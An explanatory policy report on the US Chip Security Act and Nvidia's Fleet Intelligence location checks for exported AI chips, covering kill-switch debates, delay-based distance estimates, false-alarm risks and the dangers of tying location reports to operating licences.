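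A design could limit the risk of a software bug halting a chip by giving only a small, formally verified licence check the ability to stop it. Separate, more flexible code would examine workloads and send reports. A mistake in that code would produce a false report for someone to investigate, but the chip would keep running in the meantime. A chip whose operator was cheating would also keep running until the regulator refused the next licence.

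## The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's location checks

The layer of hardware governance closest to becoming mandatory is code that can report on a chip but cannot stop it. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a way to verify that exported AI chips have not ended up in countries such as China. Although the bill has not become law, Nvidia has announced that some overseas customers must run software that helps locate their chips. Both measures resemble attestation, and neither currently requires a usage meter or a licence that a chip needs to keep running.

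### What the Act requires

Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton sponsored a companion bill in the Senate. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses the bill, expects it to make export controls more effective. The Senate text published by the U.S. Congress defined a "chip security mechanism" in one line covering almost any software, firmware, hardware or physical measure. In June 2026, Huizenga offered a much more detailed version for the annual defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

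Huizenga's version applies to advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, that the Commerce Department already controls for export. It covers only products designed or marketed for data centres, and excludes ordinary central processors and network switches. It places no requirements on chips inside the United States, or on companies that manufacture chips to someone else's design. Four kinds of mechanism would qualify:

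| Mechanism | How it works | How an honest owner might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Someone periodically checks or counts the chips at the approved site | A chip is away for repair |
| Company statement | A US-based company, or another that Commerce trusts, confirms that it can account for every chip | The inventory lists a replaced board under its old serial number |
| Location check | A trusted server exchanges signals with the chip's software or firmware to estimate its distance | The network is slow or down |
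| Another method | Commerce decides that it shows "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip | Depends on the method |

The bill uses "attestations" to mean statements made by people at a company, not by chips. To use this option, a US-based company must keep continuous control of the chips and supervise any repairs. A large American cloud company could probably comply without adding any code to its chips, and the complexity argument would then hardly apply to it. Commerce may also set different requirements for different regions and companies.

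If the bill became law in December 2026, the main deadlines would be:

| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
| Commerce reports to Congress on possible mechanisms and their costs | July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes regulations | September 2027 |
| Exported chips must have a mechanism, under a final rule | December 2027 |
| Commerce makes the first of four yearly reports on stronger mechanisms | December 2028 |
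| Commerce may require stronger mechanisms from that first report | December 2030 |

The Act requires the first study to cover cost and technical feasibility, but only the later ones must examine whether a mechanism slows chips down or introduces new vulnerabilities. By then, the first mechanisms will have been in use for up to a year. The Act doesn't explicitly require any of the studies to estimate how often an honest owner would fail a check. The first mechanisms are limited to techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law, which favours simple ones.

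#### The clause on kill switches

Huizenga's version addresses wrongful stops by providing that nothing in the bill "may be construed to direct" Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functionality, such as a kill switch or geofencing (which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area). The same limit applies to location checks that need physical changes to hardware and to mechanisms that would meaningfully weaken a chip's cybersecurity.

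The clause protects owners less than a ban would because, on its plain wording, it means only that the Act does not order Commerce to require a kill switch, not that Commerce is forbidden to require one. Another line preserves Commerce's powers under existing export law. The later studies must also consider ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of chips, a phrase broad enough to include licensing. A chip maker could argue that Congress clearly meant to exclude kill switches, and a court might agree. Congress could settle the matter by writing that Commerce "may not require" them.

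#### Reports of failed checks

Commerce's final rule could also require a report to the department whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. A chip that cannot respond because its data centre has lost its network connection would then be treated the same as one smuggled into China. The rule would have to allow reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism before a report is due, but the bill does not specify how long. Such a rule would also cover attempts to disable a mechanism, so an administrator who removed a faulty location program while fixing a server might have to explain why.

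An earlier version made these reports compulsory. The final rule "includes" the reporting requirement in the text that a House committee passed in March, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Huizenga's June text changes this to "may include". Rehman argues that the Act is too weak and too slow. Inspections need only be periodic, so a smuggler could know when to put the chips back, and the deadline for the first mechanisms has grown from 180 days to a year. The longer deadline helps honest owners because it leaves time to test the mechanisms before anyone has to rely on them.

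### Progress through Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the bill by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. MeriTalk reported that the House passed its defence bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July 2026, while the Senate's version was stalled.

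On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the final defence package. Politico called this a significant endorsement, as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that Scott's was the last approval needed, because House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures. As of 5 December, the Act was close to passing but not yet law, and negotiators could still change the wording, including the clause on kill switches.

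The other two bills complement the Chip Security Act. The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and would address Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips. As Faisal describes them, neither bill would add code to an AI chip.

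Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saw no need for more controls in November, saying that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" (PBS News, *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). Beijing denounced the three measures as a threat to global supply chains when lawmakers moved to put them into the defence bill in July (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

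### The dispute over tracking and kill switches

Foster's original plan went further than the Act. In 2025 he told Reuters that he wanted rules to track chips after sale and to prevent them from starting up if they were not properly licensed under export controls. The bill kept only the tracking, but people debating it since then have often treated the two ideas as one proposal.

In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. According to Fortune (2025), they cited unnamed American AI experts as saying that Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips. They also pointed to the American lawmakers' call for tracking. An allegation from unnamed experts is weak evidence that such functions existed, but the episode shows that a foreign government may treat a proposal for tracking as a sign of remote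 control. That could reduce Nvidia's sales even if the company never builds a kill switch.

Nvidia replied in August with a post in English and Chinese denying that its chips had kill switches, back doors or spyware. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that the company also urged American policymakers to drop proposals for hardware-level tracking or disabling, calling them a gift to hackers. It argued that a built-in control is a permanent flaw and a single point of failure, because anyone who gains access to it can use it. The company wrote that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor," according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025).

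This argument is sound when applied to a kill switch. It extends to availability what Abelson and colleagues argued in 2015, and the outages at CrowdStrike and Google show that a single point of failure can fail without a hacker. The argument is much weaker against tracking, because a location report need not be secret and an intruder who takes over a system that only receives reports cannot use it to turn chips off. In its post, Nvidia also distinguished hardware controls from optional software that the user controls, such as the features that find a lost phone. Nvidia's own tracking software fitted that description until the company made it compulsory for some customers.

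The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Act, calling its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster has since said that Nvidia's representatives privately told him tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises his November interview with MIT Technology Review, in which he recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

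A sponsor's memory of a private conversation would not settle the question by itself, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters in 2025 agreed with Foster that the technology was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that supports location checks, also considers software versions cheap and feasible. Less than three weeks after Foster's interview, Nvidia itself announced that it would require such software. It therefore looks wrong to call a rough location check infeasible. A fairer objection was that the checks were untested, because a tool that works for willing customers may not work against owners who want to deceive it.

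### How Fleet Intelligence locates a chip

Nvidia announced the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 and described it in a headline as "opt-in". Its main purpose was to help data centres look after their chips. A customer installs a program called an agent on its own servers. The agent sends data on the chips' condition and performance, known as telemetry, to a service where the customer can see all of its sites together. The data travels only in that direction, and the service cannot change a chip's settings or disable it.

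On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory outside the United States for "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The tool is free, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* had already reported a similar condition, that cloud companies in Southeast Asia must join a monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners.

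*Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia also plans to inspect sites in person. It calls the tracking "hardware-level", but other accounts describe software. Software that a customer installs is a far smaller change than a circuit that nobody can remove.

Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location from server telemetry and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is about as many as the largest single sites had in mid-2024, so most of Nvidia's data-centre chips are still not covered.

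#### Distance from delay

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server sends a signal and gets the reply one millisecond later, the signal has covered at most 200 kilometres in total, so the chip is at most 100 kilometres away. In general:

maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × delay in milliseconds

If a server in Singapore checks the location of a chip just across the border in Malaysia and gets a reply in half a millisecond, the chip must be within 50 kilometres. If congestion adds 20 milliseconds, the limit grows to 2,050 kilometres, which is far enough to include the Chinese island of Hainan. The server can then no longer rule out that the chip is in China, even though the chip has not moved.

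Congestion can make a chip look farther away but never closer, so one fast reply is enough to clear a chip, however many slow ones came before it. If a server sent a hundred signals over a day and kept the fastest reply, short periods of congestion would not affect the result. A broken undersea cable could still make a chip look too far away, because every signal might take a longer route for weeks.

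Voltgrid News reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of the location checks at about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to tell which country a chip is in, except near a border. The checks cannot detect that a chip has moved to a different company's building in the same city.

Someone faking a chip's location cannot make a signal travel faster but might have another computer near the server answer. The chip therefore has to sign its reply with a private key, as in remote attestation. The TEE.fail attack showed that someone with physical access may be able to extract such a key, so a signed reply is good evidence but not proof. A smuggler can more easily avoid the check by not installing the agent. A failure to reply is then the main sign that a chip has gone missing, but it is also the most likely result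 of an innocent fault.

### What can still go wrong

A tool that can only report avoids most of the availability risk. If the agent loses its connection, misreads a sensor or receives a badly formed reply, the chip keeps computing, so engineers do not have to choose between failing open and failing closed inside the chip. A tool that could enforce its own findings would need almost perfect accuracy in a large training cluster, while a report-only tool can be wrong fairly often as long as someone checks its findings.

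#### A program on many servers

The agent still adds new code to every server that runs it. Agents that read hardware data often run with administrator rights, and a fault in such an agent could fill a disk, use up memory or crash the driver it reads from. If the agent ran as an ordinary program, a crash would only stop the reports. Even a small slowdown on one chip would hold up a synchronous training job.

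The larger danger is a bad or malicious update. An intruder who took over the process that distributes the agent might reach servers at many otherwise unrelated companies subject to Nvidia's requirement. One-way telemetry does not prevent this, because the agent has to receive updates and any timing check needs signals in both directions.

These are the risks of ordinary monitoring software, and operators know how to reduce them. They can give the agent as few rights as possible, try each update on a few servers first, and uninstall the agent in an emergency, much as Falcon's customers deleted the faulty file in 2024. No rollback counter or sealed enclosure prevents operators from removing Fleet Intelligence. They may have to explain to Nvidia why reporting stopped, but their chips will work in the meantime.

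#### A central record

Huizenga's version of the Chip Security Act would let Commerce keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip the Act covers. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory because it could also help verify a future AI treaty. Nvidia's service would hold similar information about its customers, and Faisal reports that the software can track processors for US government audits.

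A store of locations is less dangerous than the stores of keys that worried Abelson and colleagues, since nobody can use it to read messages or stop a chip. But a foreign government could use it to find data centres to spy on or sabotage, and a competitor could learn from usage data when a company had started a large training run. In *Nvidia will KI-Cloud-Anbieter außerhalb der USA zur Standortprüfung seiner Chips verpflichten*, Seyfferth (2026) advises companies that rent from neoclouds on what to clarify about the service. These companies have reason to ask because the telemetry may reflect their work, even though the cloud company installs the agent.

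The Act would have Commerce seek public comments on how to share information securely, and consider how the rules should work in countries with strict data laws. It sets no standard for protecting the record itself. A false entry could also harm an honest owner, who could face an investigation if an intruder or a careless clerk changed the approved address of 5,000 chips.

#### People acting on false alarms

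A report-only tool leaves people to decide how to respond, and their decisions can also stop an honest company's work. Nvidia might delay a shipment or refuse partner status while it investigated a missing report. Commerce could hold up permission for further exports, and a breach of the Act would count as a breach of export-control law. A cloud company waiting for 10,000 new chips would lose the use of them, just as if someone had switched them off, but its existing chips would be unaffected and it could argue its case before the loss grew.

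How often this happened would depend largely on how the investigators counted alarms. In an invented example, the tool covers 100,000 chips split equally among ten sites, and ordinary network faults disconnect each site four times a year for 12 hours at a time. If every disconnected chip counted as a separate alarm, the system would raise 400,000 false alarms a year, and staff would soon learn to ignore them. Counting one alarm per site outage would reduce the total to 40, few enough for someone to telephone the operator each time.

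The pattern of missing reports would also help distinguish theft from network failure. When a network fails, all the chips at a site usually stop reporting at once and resume together. Stolen chips stop reporting while the rest of the site keeps working, and they do not come back. A smuggler could time a theft to match a real outage, but the stolen chips would still be missing when the others resumed reporting. Investigators who waited three days before acting would avoid almost all the false alarms in this example and lose little, because stolen chips take time to ship and install elsewhere.

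### If a missed report blocked a licence

Foster has not given up on the part of his plan that the Act left out. Newsroom America reports that he intends to introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect. If renewal depended on a recent location report, the same tool would carry most of the risks that the report-only version avoids:

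| Fault or attack | Report-only tool | Report needed for a licence |
|---|---|---|
| A site loses its network connection | Someone has to explain the missing reports | The chips stop if their licences run out first |
| An update crashes the agent everywhere | Nvidia temporarily loses sight of its customers' chips | Chips at many sites could stop within the same few days |
| Congestion makes chips look too far away | Investigators check the sites | Honest owners cannot renew |
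| An attacker floods the location servers | The reports become unreliable | The attacker can stop chips without breaking into them |
| An intruder edits the approved locations | An honest owner may face questions | The intruder can choose whose chips stop |

If every missed report blocked its chip immediately, the network faults in the earlier example would make each site lose 48 hours of computing a year. Across 100,000 chips that is 200,000 chip-days, more than a fifth of the computing that Meta used in the 54 days of Llama 3 training. A grace period longer than 12 hours would prevent all of this loss, but would let a stolen chip run for that much longer. Offline licences stored in advance would also prevent the loss.

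A check required before a chip connects would be harder to relax. It would happen just after a repair or a power cut, when a site is least likely to have a working network, and all the chips at the site would need it at once. The location servers would then receive the same kind of rush of requests that slowed Google's recovery in 2025, and a check based on delay would be least accurate when the servers were busiest. A chip that had passed recently could be allowed to restart using its last result, if that result survived the loss of power.

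Blocking would also require moving enforcement into the chip's firmware, because an owner could easily escape a rule that depended on an agent by deleting it from the server. The firmware could keep the chip from working without a signed result from the location server. Rollback protection, signing keys and certificates would then all affect whether an honest owner's chip could run, and the owner could no longer fix a problem by uninstalling software. Nvidia's August 2025 argument would apply in full to this design.

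Congress could link location reports to licences more safely by having a person investigate missed reports. Renewals would continue during the inquiry, so an honest owner with a broken cable would lose nothing. The issuer would refuse the next licence only after an inspector had failed to find the chips. If the inquiry took 30 days, a thief would gain up to 30 days of computing, plus the time covered by any licences stored on the chip.
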